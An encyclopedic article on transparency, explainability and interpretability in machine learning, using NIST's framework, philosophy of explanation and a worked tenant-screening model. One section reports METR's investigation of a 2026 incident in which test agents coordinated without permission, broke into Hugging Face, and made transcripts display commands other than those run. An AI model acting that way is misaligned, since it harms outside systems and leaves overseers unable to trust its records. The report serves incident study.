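# Transparency of data, algorithms and information use as a basis for explaining machine learning

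## Three questions about a machine learning system

In machine learning, transparency means that information about a system and its outputs is available to the people who deal with it. The information may concern the data the system learned from, the algorithms it uses, or the facts it used to produce a particular output. Lawmakers and standards bodies often treat transparency as the basis for explanation. The argument is that if a bank's software refuses a loan, nobody can explain the refusal without knowing what the software contained and what information it received. How far this argument holds depends partly on what the person asking wants to know. An engineer may want to find the step in the calculation that needs fixing, while the refused applicant may want to know what the refusal means and whether it was based on a mistake.

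The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce, divides such requests into three questions: what happened, how, and why. Knowing the parts of a machine learning system makes these questions easier to understand.

### From training data to an output

In conventional programming a person writes the rules that the computer follows, whereas in machine learning a procedure derives the rules from examples that a person supplies. Suppose a landlord wants software to screen applicants for flats and has records of past tenants to use as examples, which are called the training data. Each record gives the tenant's years of rental history at the time of applying, the ratio of income to rent, whether any earlier landlord had filed to evict the tenant, and whether the tenant then paid the rent.

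Somebody next chooses a family of models, which amounts to a formula with blanks in it. The landlord's formula is

z = a + b × years of rental history + c × income-to-rent ratio + d × eviction filing

where the filing counts as 1 if there was one and 0 if there was not. A second formula, 1/(1+e^-z), turns the score z into a probability that the tenant will pay. A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a high positive score gives a probability close to 1, and a very negative score gives one close to 0. Statisticians call this kind of model logistic regression. The blanks a, b, c and d are the model's weights.

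Filling in the blanks is the job of the learning algorithm. It might start with every weight at zero, so that every past tenant gets a probability of 0.5, and then compare these guesses with what the tenants did. Take a tenant with three years of rental history who paid. The right answer was 1 and the guess was 0.5, so the guess was 0.5 too low. The algorithm multiplies that error by the input (3) and by a small step size (say 0.1), and raises the weight on rental history by the result, 0.15. A tenant with an eviction filing who stopped paying got a guess 0.5 too high, and this record lowers the weight on filings by 0.05. The algorithm goes through the records again and again, until further changes hardly improve the fit. Suppose that it stops at

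z = -1.0 + 0.5 × years of rental history + 0.4 × income-to-rent ratio - 1.2 × eviction filing

This formula, with its numbers in place, is the trained model. When a new person applies, the software puts that person's three facts into the formula and computes a probability, and the landlord accepts the applicant if it is 0.60 or more. This step does not use the learning algorithm. The landlord, not the learning algorithm, chose the threshold of 0.60 by deciding how much risk to accept.

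The words "algorithm" and "data" cause a good deal of confusion here because each can refer to two things. A person who demands to see the landlord's algorithm could mean the learning algorithm, a textbook procedure that thousands of other organisations use, or the trained model, which holds everything particular to this landlord's screening. "Data" can mean the past tenants' records that shape the model's weights or the facts about an applicant that the model takes as inputs. An error in the past records affects every later applicant a little, while an error in an applicant's own facts affects one decision, possibly a great deal.

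Language models have the same parts on a much larger scale. The training data are text, the input is a passage of text such as a user's request, and the output is a probability for each word or word fragment that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the passage and runs the model again. Anyone can see what the -1.2 does in the landlord's formula, but a large language model has billions of weights, and hardly any of them has a meaning that a person could read off this way.

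### What happened, how and why

The three questions come from NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, voluntary guidance released on 26 January 2023. The framework covers far more than language models. NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) defines an AI system as any engineered system that works towards given objectives and produces outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that affect a real or virtual environment. This definition includes a landlord's formula with four weights.

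The definitions are in NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the chapter of the framework on what makes an AI system trustworthy. NIST lists seven characteristics, ranging from reliability and safety to privacy and fairness, and several of them combine two properties. Three of these properties relate to explanation: transparency, which NIST pairs with accountability, and explainability and interpretability, which it pairs with each other.

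Transparency is the extent to which information about a system and its outputs is available to the people who interact with it, whether or not they know they are doing so. It can answer the question "what happened". NIST includes in its scope design decisions, training data, the model's training and structure, its intended uses, and who made deployment decisions and when. For the landlord's software, "what happened" therefore includes events from long before the applicant applied. NIST describes meaningful transparency as giving people the level of information that suits their role, their knowledge and the stage the system has reached, and does not recommend access to everything.

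Explainability refers to "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation". It can answer how a decision came about. The benefits NIST lists are mostly for the people who look after systems, because explainable systems are easier to debug, monitor, document and audit.

Interpretability concerns what a system's output means in light of the system's intended purpose. With it, users can understand "why" the system made a decision and what the decision means to them. "Why" has several senses, and NIST's wording conflates two of them. When people cannot make sense of an output, NIST suggests telling them why the system made that prediction or recommendation.

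NIST calls the three properties "distinct characteristics that support each other" and does not say that one of them must come first. It does say that accountability presupposes transparency. It adds that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate, secure or fair, though it is difficult to determine whether an opaque system is any of these things. It also says that recording where training data came from, and tracing a system's decisions to parts of those data, can help with transparency and accountability. NIST does not claim that explaining a system requires disclosure. That view may well be right, but it needs an argument that the framework does not provide.

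NIST is revising the framework, at least partly for political reasons, so its definitions of transparency, explainability and interpretability may change. In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The definitions mention none of these subjects, so the instruction gives no reason to change them, but NIST could revise more than it was told to. No draft appears to be public as of early October 2026, so it is unknown whether the definitions will still use "what happened", "how" and "why". Version 1.0 remains the current text. In April 2026 NIST released a concept note for a supplement to it on critical infrastructure, and NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), the agency's topic page for the whole field, still listed the framework when NIST last modified the page on 30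 September 2026.

### Where "how" and "why" come from

NIST refers readers to work it published earlier for its definitions of the second and third properties. The distinction between them is the main thesis of *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), which draws it from experimental psychology. In this account, an explanation describes the mechanism or implementation that led to an output, often so that somebody can improve it. An interpretation puts the output in context by relating it to the system's intended purpose and to the goals, values and preferences of its users.

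A car's "check engine" light shows the difference between an explanation and an interpretation. When the light comes on, the explanation might be that the car's internal program detected irregularities in the flow of fuel. The interpretation, for the driver, is that the car needs to go to a mechanic. The driver can act on that without understanding the explanation, which is more useful to the mechanic, who already knows that something is wrong.

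Broniatowski applies the same distinction to a medical case, in which a doctor uses a logistic regression model to help decide whether to prescribe antibiotics for a throat infection. The explanation lists the model's weights and the patient's symptoms, multiplies each symptom by its weight, and uses the sum to calculate a probability of 5 to 10 per cent that the illness is bacterial. The interpretation starts from what matters to the doctor and patient: antibiotics would almost certainly not help, they could have unpleasant side effects, and unnecessary prescriptions encourage resistant bacteria that harm other people. Both lead to the same recommendation, but an explanation is wrong if the model did not compute the output that way, while an interpretation is wrong if it misstates what the output means for the purpose at hand.

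This difference matters most when a system does exactly what its designers specified and still does its job badly. Broniatowski gives the example of a classifier that sorts job applicants' CVs by merit before an interview. We can explain precisely how it labelled a candidate "not eligible" by naming the reference candidates it used for comparison and the weight it gave each attribute. We could describe the process just as precisely if the classifier had sorted people by age or race. To judge the sorting defective, we need to know its purpose, and the mechanism does not contain that information.

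Broniatowski gives the example of an algorithm that recommends that a landlord reject an applicant who has no rental history. To explain the recommendation, an analyst states that the model is a logistic regression with certain weights, puts the applicant's values into the equation, and observes that the resulting probability is below the threshold. The explanation need not single out the rental history, although an analyst with enough expertise might notice that it contributed most to the result. The interpretation is that the applicant looks like a risk because there is no record of the applicant ever having paid rent. An applicant can understand this without knowing any machine learning, given some idea of why landlords care about rental histories, and can see from it that the remedy is to establish one.

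Broniatowski remarks in passing that interpretability may enable transparency here, since it helps people understand why the landlord turned them down. This reverses the usual order, in which disclosure comes before understanding, and is another reason not to read a fixed sequence into NIST's three questions.

Outside NIST, these terms have varying meanings. Computer scientists often use "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeably, as Broniatowski notes, and those who do separate them disagree on the distinction. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist whose definitions Broniatowski quotes, calls a model interpretable if its form obeys constraints that make it useful to someone or faithful to knowledge of the domain. She reserves "explainable" for cases where someone builds a second model afterwards to account for a first one that nobody can understand. Many researchers who work on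 neural networks, the kind of model behind current language models, use "interpretability" for the study of which weights and internal signals produce a given behaviour. In NIST's terms that study belongs to explainability, so a laboratory's "interpretability research" usually addresses NIST's "how" question and not its "why" question.

### One rejected application

Broniatowski's applicant has no rental history, so the explanation and the interpretation both start from a true fact. In practice, the facts can be wrong. A footnote in the same work cites "Locked Out", a series of news reports about loan and rental applications that failed because someone had cleaned, recorded or transferred data badly, and about the trouble applicants had getting their records corrected. The invented landlord's model can show how such an error affects each of the three answers.

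An applicant has 2 years of rental history and an income 2.5 times the rent. The applicant's file also contains one eviction filing, which a tenant-screening company found by searching court records by name. The filing belongs to a different person with the same name, but neither the landlord nor the applicant knows this yet.

*What happened?* The software received the values 2, 2.5 and 1. The first two came from the applicant's form and payslips and the third from the screening company. The trained model, with the weights given earlier, produced a probability of 0.45. This was below the landlord's threshold of 0.60, and the landlord rejected the application. A fuller record would also include the court case number and the date of birth and address of the tenant in that case.

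*How did the model arrive at 0.45?* It multiplied each value by its weight and added the results. The last column shows the same calculation without the filing.

| Term | Weight × value | Contribution | Contribution without the filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | -1.0 | -1.0 | -1.0 |
| Years of rental history | 0.5 × 2 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Income-to-rent ratio | 0.4 × 2.5 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Eviction filing | -1.2 × 1 | -1.2 | 0 |
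| Score z | | -0.2 | 1.0 |
| Probability, 1/(1+e^-z) | | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Decision at 0.60 | | Reject | Accept |

With the filing the applicant fails, and without it, all else equal, the applicant passes comfortably. The filing was decisive.

*Why did the model mark the applicant down, and what does the result mean?* The application failed because of an earlier eviction case. The model is meant to pick out people who are likely to pay the rent, and it treats an eviction filing as a strong sign of trouble because past tenants with filings paid less reliably. A probability of 0.45 means that, on the facts in the file, the applicant is slightly more likely than not to fall behind, which is more risk than the landlord accepts.

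The answer to "how" is correct. It uses the model's real weights, the sum is right, and it identifies the input that decided the outcome. But suppose a second applicant also has 2 years of history and a ratio of 2.5, and a former landlord really did take this applicant to court. The model receives the same three numbers, so it returns the same 0.45 with the same explanation. Studying the weights or the arithmetic therefore cannot distinguish the two applicants. They differ in where the 1 came from, and the formula contains no information about the data's source. Comparing the court record with the first applicant's date of birth and address reveals the mistake.

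The answer to "why" is worse, because it gives the applicant false information. The model does treat filings as a sign of trouble, but this applicant has not been in that kind of trouble. Advice drawn from the model has the same fault. A probability of 0.60 requires a score of about 0.405, so the applicant is about 0.605 short. About fifteen more months of renting (0.605 divided by 0.5 is 1.21 years) or an income of just over four times the rent would make up the difference. Both statements are accurate about the model, but an applicant who followed either would be compensating for a stranger's court case by waiting more than a year or looking for a far better-paid job.

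An applicant who has never faced eviction and hears "you were rejected because of an eviction filing" will know that something is wrong. The explanation tells the applicant which of the three facts to dispute, but the applicant still needs the record to convince the landlord. The landlord sees only the applicant's denial and an entry from a screening company, and people who have been through an eviction case also have a motive to deny it. The case number and the date of birth settle the dispute for both the applicant and the landlord.

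The record is not enough on its own either, because it does not show whether correcting an error would change the decision. Suppose it also showed that the applicant had rented for 3 years, not 2. Correcting that fact alone would raise the score to 0.3 and the probability to 0.57, and the application would still be rejected. Someone reading the record would learn of both errors but would need the calculation to find that correcting the filing alone would have changed the decision.

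## What "how" and "why" ask, and what they take from "what happened"

The landlord and the applicant disagreed about the eviction filing, but both accepted that the software had rejected the application. Most requests for an explanation start from an accepted fact. There is an old argument that they must, because nobody can give the reason for something that did not occur. If so, "how" and "why" both depend on "what happened" to establish what is being explained. The strength of that dependence varies with the question, and "why" covers several questions that require different records.

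### The fact and the reason

Aristotle distinguishes knowing that something is so from knowing why it is so in the *Posterior Analytics*, his fourth-century BC treatise on scientific knowledge. He says that people look for the reason once they have the fact, as when someone who knows that the sun is in eclipse goes on to ask why. He allows that the fact and the reason sometimes become clear together, but denies that anyone can know the reason before the fact.

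One of his examples is that planets, unlike stars, do not twinkle. An observer who knows that nearby lights do not twinkle can infer from the planets' steady light that they are near. This establishes that they are near but not why, since steady light does not bring anything closer. The same statements do give a reason when the inference runs from nearness to steady light, because being near makes the light steady. The landlord's model allows the same two inferences. An analyst who knows the rejected applicant's rental history, income ratio and probability of 0.45 can work out from the formula that the file contains an eviction filing. The analyst has then found out about the filing, but an explanation would start from the filing and derive the 0.45.

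Now suppose that the model returned 0.73 for an applicant, above the landlord's threshold of 0.60, but a clerk sent a rejection letter by mistake. The applicant asks why the software rejected the application. An analyst who trusts the letter and has only the formula can plausibly answer that two years is a short rental history and that each further year would have added 0.5 to the score. This answer describes the formula correctly but can't explain a rejection by the software, because the software accepted the application. The applicant needs to be told this, and can then ask why the letter was wrong. Aristotle's own example is the goat-stag. Because no such animal exists, he says, a person can know what the word means but not what a goat-stag is.

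This mistake is easier to make with language models. A user may paste in a passage from another model or a doctored screenshot and ask a chatbot why it wrote that. The chatbot can still generate a fluent reply, because the request contains enough material for one. A stored copy of the original exchange would show whether the chatbot wrote the passage.

The applicant could also have asked why the model would reject someone with a file like this one. That question makes sense even if no such person has ever applied, and it can be answered from the formula. So the rule that the fact comes first applies to explanations of particular outputs, but not to questions about the model in general, which do not depend on any particular output.

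### Rejected rather than accepted, and this applicant rather than that one

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen gave a more exact account of what a why-question takes for granted in *The Scientific Image* (1980). In his analysis a why-question has three parts:

Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩

P is the topic, the statement the questioner wants explained. X is the contrast class, which contains P and its alternatives. R is the relevance relation, which determines what sort of fact counts as an answer. A direct answer has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A", where A stands in relation R to P and X. The question presupposes that P is true, that the other members of X are false, and that at least one relevant A is true. If P is false, the question does not arise and the right response is a correction, as with the clerk's letter.

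Van Fraassen's medical example shows how much the contrast class matters. Paresis occurs only as a late effect of untreated syphilis, and most untreated patients never get it. Syphilis therefore explains why the mayor has paresis when the other townspeople do not, but it does not explain why the mayor has it when other untreated patients do not.

The same thing happens with the landlord's software. Applicant B applied in the same week as A, the rejected applicant, while applicant C applied in March, when the landlord's threshold was still 0.40.

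| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of rental history | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Income-to-rent ratio | 2.5 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Eviction filing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score z | -0.2 | 1.0 | -0.2 |
| Probability | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| Threshold at the time | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Decision | Reject | Accept | Accept |

The filing explains why the software rejected A rather than accepting A, since A would have passed without it. To find that out, an analyst needs the weights, the current threshold and A's three inputs.

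Why did it reject A rather than B? The filing cannot explain the difference, because B has one too. B's score is 1.2 higher, with 1.0 of that from two more years of renting and 0.2 from a better income ratio. An analyst now needs B's file as well as A's, both to make this comparison and to check that B passed, which the question assumes.

A and C have identical inputs and scores. The system rejected A rather than C only because the landlord raised the threshold after March. Nobody could discover this from the two files or the weights, so a landlord who overwrites the old setting without keeping a dated copy can no longer explain the different outcomes.

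Choosing a contrast does not always leave a single answer. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, a law review article (Selbst and Barocas, 2018), discusses a case that the legal scholar Winnie Taylor invented in 1980. A lender adds up points for eight features, such as whether the applicant owns a home or has a telephone, and an applicant falls one point short. A gain on any of the eight would have changed the result, so the lender could list all eight as the principal reason. Similarly, a longer rental history or a higher income would have been enough for Applicant A. The relevance relation narrows the choice. If A wants to know which entry to check for mistakes, the filing is the obvious candidate, while someone who wants to apply again next year may care more about income.

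Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected, in *Van Fraassen on Explanation* (1987), that the account puts hardly any restriction on R. They argued that with a suitable relevance relation, any true statement can be part of the explanation of any other, so the positions of the planets on somebody's birthday could explain the date of that person's death. For a computer model, we can partly solve this problem by counting a fact as relevant only if the output depended on it. A's star sign is then irrelevant, because the formula doesn't use it. But this solution comes from outside van Fraassen's theory, and applying it requires knowledge of the mechanism, so a good answer to "why" here depends on an answer to "how".

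### Purpose, cause and justification

The contrasts so far all concern what led to a decision, but a "why" question can also be about the decision's purpose. Weller (2017), in *Challenges for Transparency*, says "why" can mean either towards what purpose, in the future, or due to what cause, in the past. Selbst and Barocas add a question about the rules themselves, "Why are these the rules?"

Applicant A could mean any of the three. The filing and a trained model that subtracts 1.2 for it caused the rejection. An earlier cause was the payment record of previous tenants with filings. The purpose was to spare the landlord unpaid rent. The third question is whether a filing should count against an applicant at all, and whether it should cancel out 2.4 years of renting, as it does in this formula (1.2 divided by 0.5). A landlord might answer the first two questions fully and honestly without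 addressing the third.

People can also answer one of these questions in place of another. Weller distinguishes the audience of an explanation from its beneficiary. An online shop may tell a customer that it is recommending a product because of an earlier purchase. This may accurately state the cause, but the shop may say it because customers who read it buy more. Weller points out that a system's owner may choose, from many faithful explanations, one that serves the owner's goals.

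NIST takes the system's purpose as settled in its "why" question. The past cause falls mostly under its "how" question. Neither question covers whether the rule is good, and Selbst and Barocas think most thinking about explanation goes wrong on this point.

### Why these are the rules

Selbst and Barocas distinguish two complaints about machine learning that people often confuse. One is that a model is inscrutable, meaning its rules are so complex, numerous and interdependent that nobody can grasp them. Their test is whether a person could work through, at least in part, what the model would do with a given input. This is hardest when a model considers many variables, when its output moves up and down as an input steadily rises, or when a tiny change in an input sometimes makes the output jump.

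A model is nonintuitive when people can see the rule but cannot think of a sensible story to explain it. Selbst and Barocas avoid the word "counterintuitive", which would imply that the rule contradicts an expectation, because they mean a relationship about which people have no intuition. One study they cite found that employees who had installed a web browser other than the one supplied with their computer stayed in their jobs longer. A hiring model could use that fact in a one-line rule. An executive at the company involved suggested that such people are informed consumers who make active choices. That may be true, but if the study had found the opposite, it would be easy to invent an equally good story that people who change their browsers are restless and soon leave.

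A real credit-scoring system that Taylor described had both problems. Applicants who had lived at their address for less than six months got 39 points. The score fell to 30 for stays between six months and about a year and a half, then to 27 for stays up to about three and a half years, and did not reach 39 again until seven and a half years. Selbst and Barocas use the system to show how complexity defeats a simple notice of reasons. The residence rule is not hard to follow when written out, but nobody can tell from it why a newcomer should be a better risk than someone who has lived in the same place for three years.

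Making a model readable resolves the first complaint but not the second. Selbst and Barocas accept that people must know what a rule is before they can judge it. But a description of the rule does not say whether it is justified, and they argue that people use intuition to decide that. A reader sees that a lender counts missed payments, thinks of a reason for it and approves. Intuition works well when a rule is plainly sensible or plainly bad, but it fails on the strange cases in between, and people value machine learning largely because it finds patterns that would not have occurred to anyone. Restricting models to causal relationships would not help much either, since the causes of human behaviour can be as odd as any correlation.

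One response to a relationship that nobody can explain is to treat it as suspect. Pauline Kim, a legal scholar whom Selbst and Barocas discuss, would make a model illegal if it disadvantages a protected group and relies on a relationship with no plausible explanation. Engineers who inspect models for errors tend towards the opposite default, removing relationships that are obviously wrong and keeping those that are merely puzzling. Selbst and Barocas think both sides need a default only because intuition can't settle these cases, and they propose looking at how the model was developed.

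For credit scoring, they ask what the lender wanted and what limited it. A lender may want to avoid defaults, which leads to a model that predicts default, or to make as much profit as possible, which leads to one that predicts profit per applicant. A lender that wants to reach people whom other lenders overlook may also predict default, but pay for unusual data about people without a credit history. Developers also decide how to treat outliers, which features to try and how much to tune the model, and somebody decides whether staff may overrule the result. Much of this can't be recovered from the finished weights. If the landlord's developer once built a version without eviction filings, found it nearly as accurate and dropped it because a client preferred the other, the formula will be the same as if that version had never existed. This is why they conclude that answering "Why are these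 the rules?" requires documents about the development and some way for outsiders to get them.

The argument is strongest on what the developers knew and considered, and less decisive on whether the rule is a good one. An outsider with the landlord's training data could build the version without filings and measure what the filings add, and would not need the developer's notes. One question under disparate-impact doctrine in US employment law, as Selbst and Barocas describe it, is whether an equally effective but less discriminatory alternative existed, and such an experiment can help answer it. But the experiment requires the training data, and the trained model alone provides neither the data nor the documents. Documents also have a weakness that the experiment lacks, because the people who write them are often the people whose choices are in question.

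This changes which information from "what happened" is needed to answer "why". NIST includes design decisions and training data under "what happened", so answering a question about justification uses information from the same heading as answering one about a single applicant's inputs, but the records were made months or years earlier.

### Marr's levels

The neuroscientist David Marr divided the questions differently. In *Vision* (1982), he proposed that understanding an information-processing system requires describing it at three levels, which he illustrated with a supermarket cash register. The top, computational level describes what the machine does, which is addition, and why addition is the right operation. It is right because the rules people accept for shopping match the rules of arithmetic. For instance, buying nothing costs nothing, and the order of the goods does not change the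 bill. The middle level describes the representation and the algorithm, such as decimal digits and a rule for carrying. The bottom level describes the gears or circuits that do the adding.

Carlos Zednik applied the scheme to opaque machine learning systems in *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2021). For him, a what-question is about which function the system computes from inputs to outputs, and a why-question is about which features of the world make that function suit the task, so both belong to Marr's top level. He puts how-questions at the middle level and questions about where in the system something takes place at the bottom. Like NIST, he expects different people to ask different kinds of questions.

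Marr's "what" is a different question from NIST's "what happened". Marr's levels describe what a system does in general, not what it did on a particular occasion. Like the landlord's formula, they don't cover an event such as the screening company's mistake, which falls under NIST's first question.

Marr's pairing of "what" with "why" clarifies a point that NIST's list leaves unclear. The landlord's formula computes a number between 0 and 1. We call that number the probability that a tenant will pay because we know what the landlord wants it for. If the old records were careless, it might be better to describe it as the probability that a landlord will write down that the tenant paid. The weights are the same under both descriptions, so we have to know something about the model's purpose and training data to say what it computes.

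An engineer settled the cash register's top-level description before anybody built the machine. A learning algorithm produces a model without such a description, and people supply one afterwards, sometimes wrongly. Weller mentions an image classifier that reliably told wolves from huskies on test pictures. A method for finding the part of a picture that most influenced the output could show that such a classifier relied on snow in the background. People who had described the system as recognising wolves would then have to correct their description to say that it recognised snow.

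### Order of dependence or division of labour

In the classifier example, an answer about the mechanism corrects an answer about what the system does. The same can happen with the record of a single event. Suppose the landlord's log for one applicant reads 2 years, ratio 2.5, no filing, probability 0.45. An analyst who repeats the calculation gets 0.73, so something in the log must be wrong. The software may have received a filing and failed to store it, or it may have been running an older set of weights that day. The calculation shows that there is a fault but not what it is, so the analyst has to look for other evidence of what happened.

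This does not refute Aristotle, who was describing what a person must grasp to possess the reason. An explanation of a particular output is correct only if that output occurred, however the investigator learned of it. But it would be a mistake to have one team establish the facts and a second team explain them, because the investigator may need some idea of the mechanism to notice that the reported facts are wrong.

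Answers to "how" and "why" also depend on "what happened" in a more practical way. Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, divides the field by question, and his terms differ from NIST's. He classes questions about how a model works, or how it produced a given output, as interpretability, and questions about design, testing and governance as transparency. He adds traceability, which concerns the information somebody would need to investigate the system's behaviour. A system has to record that information as it runs, because nobody can work out an explanation afterwards without it. Once the landlord's old threshold is gone, for example, studying the formula will not recover it.

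For explanations of the model in general, NIST's three questions come closer to being separate tasks. An analyst can explain how the landlord's formula works, and the landlord can say what it is for, without a record of any decision and even before anyone has applied.

### The July 2026 incident at Hugging Face

An investigation from August 2026 shows what happens to "how" and "why" questions when the facts are hard to establish. In July, agents that OpenAI was running in a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent here is a language model that carries out a long task by issuing commands to a computer and reading the results. OpenAI invited METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Two METR staff and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. METR's *Brief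 independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the events up to 13 July.

The investigators worked mainly from a copy of a message board that the agents had set up among themselves without permission, and from about 1,300 transcripts, one for each agent's run. Each transcript contained the agent's actions and its chain of thought, the text that the model generates as it works towards its next step. METR used these records to establish that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. The attack grew on 11 July until it accounted for most of the traffic on the board.

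METR also tested how complete its records were. It drew 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. From this it estimated that the agents in its collection were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board, and that the transcripts recorded a little over 90 per cent of that activity, because many transcripts had gaps.

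METR made several corrections to get this far. On its early visits, it worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had assembled by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators thought PHASEONE, a word that kept appearing in messages, was a phase of some large project. On the third visit, with a much fuller set of transcripts, they learned that it was the name of an agent that had handed out much of the work. They had also been unsure whether each name on the board always belonged to the same agent, but they could now trace almost any message to its author. Before that, any claim about who coordinated whom would have been guesswork.

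Some of the transcripts were false in places. Agents had worked out how to make a transcript display one command while the computer ran another, and METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent. In one of them, an agent appears to tell the computer to print REAL, but the output is SPOOFTEST. An investigator who took the transcript at face value might ask why the command went wrong, when in fact it never ran and a hidden command produced the output. The steps that set up the substitution are visible in the transcript, so someone who understands the method can recognise the entry as false. Here, learning how the output was produced corrected the account of what happened. Every instance METR found was a small, obvious test. METR says that sufficiently ambitious tampering might leave no trace in a transcript, but that it would then have expected to find some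 cases of intermediate size.

METR is much more cautious about motive. It writes that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that would mark the agents' work, rather than by stealing the answers. This is a contrastive claim of the kind van Fraassen describes, and the evidence for the contrast is weaker than the evidence for either motive alone. METR had an AI model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label every reason that appeared in them. Interest in the scorer appeared in 97 transcripts and interest in solutions, or in records of other agents' attempts, appeared in 89, so these counts barely distinguish the two motives. When the model had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for around 60 per cent and solutions or other agents' records for roughly 30 per cent.

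METR did not have time to check these labels carefully, and it considers the two motives often hard to tell apart. An agent might look for records of earlier attempts because they would show how the scorer had treated them. Often an agent's reasoning contained no clear account of how the attack would help, only a general hope of finding something useful. GPT-5.6 Sol, which did the labelling, was also one of the two models behind the agents under investigation, and METR found that it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. Counting labels also doesn't show that what an agent's reasoning text contains is what drove its behaviour.

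One part of the explanation is more certain. Many of the tasks were impossible to complete in the required way because of a mistake in the test, and agents had found another way to produce the right answers. In their reasoning and messages, they assumed the scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, so they did not simply submit the answers. Much of what they did was an attempt to get round that check. As METR understands it, OpenAI had no such check in place. The transcripts alone would have shown what the agents expected of the scorer, but showing that they were wrong required information about the test itself.

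METR had earlier proposed that inquiries into such incidents cover two areas, according to The Decoder's news report *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The first is the facts of the incident, including how the agents' reasoning developed. The second is whether the behaviour goes back to particular training runs, and whether the developer's planned remedies would deal with the cause. The August investigation left out the second area. One researcher told METR that the agents' training had included working with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why they took orders from one another so readily, but METR had agreed not to pursue this. So even the past cause alone can be explained at two levels: a nearer one, in the faulty tasks and the expected check, and a more distant one that would need the training records.

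METR reports at least one event without knowing why it happened. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, including those that had done most to coordinate the attack. METR thinks an outside process probably shut them down, because so many stopped together and none had been discussing a time when they would all run out of budget, but it did not check the ends of the transcripts to confirm this.

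## Data: what knowledge of the training sources explains

METR did not examine whether the agents' conduct at Hugging Face resulted from particular training runs. Investigations of trained models often stop at this point, because the training data shaped the weights but people usually can't recover the data from them. Someone who has the data must therefore disclose it. Disclosure could mean admitting that a dataset exists, publishing a summary of it, giving its provenance (where the data came from, who or what produced it, and how people changed it), or handing over the full content.

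### What each kind of disclosure can answer

Suppose the landlord's software learned from 5,000 records of past tenants. Each kind of disclosure would help with a different question.

| Disclosed | For the landlord's software | A question it can help answer |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | The model learned from records of past tenants | Is there a dataset that somebody could ask to see? |
| Summary | 5,000 records from two cities, 2012 to 2020, 6 per cent with an eviction filing | Does the model have any basis for judging an applicant from somewhere else? |
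| Provenance | A screening company matched court filings to tenants by name | Is the same kind of error likely to occur throughout the data? |
| Full content | The records themselves | Would the model predict as well without eviction filings? |

Full content need not include provenance, even though provenance is above it in the table. The wrong eviction record in the earlier example was an input about one applicant. If the same screening company also supplied the training data, some past tenants who always paid would be marked with a filing they never had. The learning algorithm would then find a weaker link between filings and unpaid rent than actually exists, and the weight on filings would be closer to zero. Someone who read all 5,000 rows would see only ones and zeros in the filing column, with no sign of a problem. Knowing that the company matched records by name would give them a reason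 to check whether the filings belonged to the right people.

Knowing where data came from can't replace examining its content either. Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, note that the public knows about child sexual abuse material in a widely used image dataset only because outside researchers could inspect it. Knowing that a dataset was crawled from the web is a reason to suspect such material, but only a search of the content can find it. They use the case to defend California's disclosure law, but that law requires developers only to describe their data, not to open it for inspection, so the example supports a stronger law.

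### From datasheets to NIST's draft templates

The best-known early proposal for documenting data is *Datasheets for Datasets*, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues circulated in 2018 and published in 2021. They took the idea from electronics, where a component comes with a sheet describing its characteristics and recommended uses. The paper proposes that a dataset's creators answer questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled it, what it is suitable for, and how they will distribute and maintain it. The creators also say whether they kept the raw data, which matters for explanation because an odd pattern in a model may come from the cleaning, and nobody can check that with only the cleaned version.

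NIST is trying to turn this kind of practice into a standard. In July 2026 it released *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) as AI 300-1, which contains draft templates for datasets and models. NIST calls the document a "zero draft", a proposal that it will hand to the bodies that write voluntary international standards. NIST took comments until 16 September 2026 and may still revise the text, and the standards bodies may then change it further.

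The dataset template has seven main entries. It requires only the one that identifies the dataset and recommends "Composition and provenance". The model template also requires only identifying information, and its entry on training is optional. Amironesei and Dunietz kept these templates loose so they would fit any organisation, and added a stricter "default profile" with more detailed entries.

The default profile makes "composition and provenance" compulsory for datasets, but under the draft's rules a compulsory entry only has to contain something, and the more detailed entries beneath it keep their own status. Naming the sources of the data is only recommended, while describing the sampling method and the chain of custody (the people and processes the data passed through) is optional. A company could therefore describe the format of its data and the period they cover, name no source, and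 still claim to conform. If there are too many sources to list, the draft suggests describing the kinds of source and how a source would have entered the dataset, for example through a web crawl.

Several optional entries would be especially useful to someone investigating a model. Cryptographic hashes are short codes computed from files, and they change if anyone alters the files. An auditor who later receives a dataset can therefore use them to confirm that it is the one the document describes. The model's lineage identifies the earlier models from which its developers derived it. The draft also recommends stating the stage of training at which developers used each training dataset.

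Many models are still published without such documents. Bajcsy and Keyrouz (2026), in *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation*, found that 753,881 of the 2,305,649 models on Hugging Face as of 22 December 2025, about a third, had no README file, where the site's users normally describe a model. Many of these may be abandoned experiments that nobody needs to understand, so the figure doesn't measure how well developers document the models that people use.

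#### The objection about whole systems

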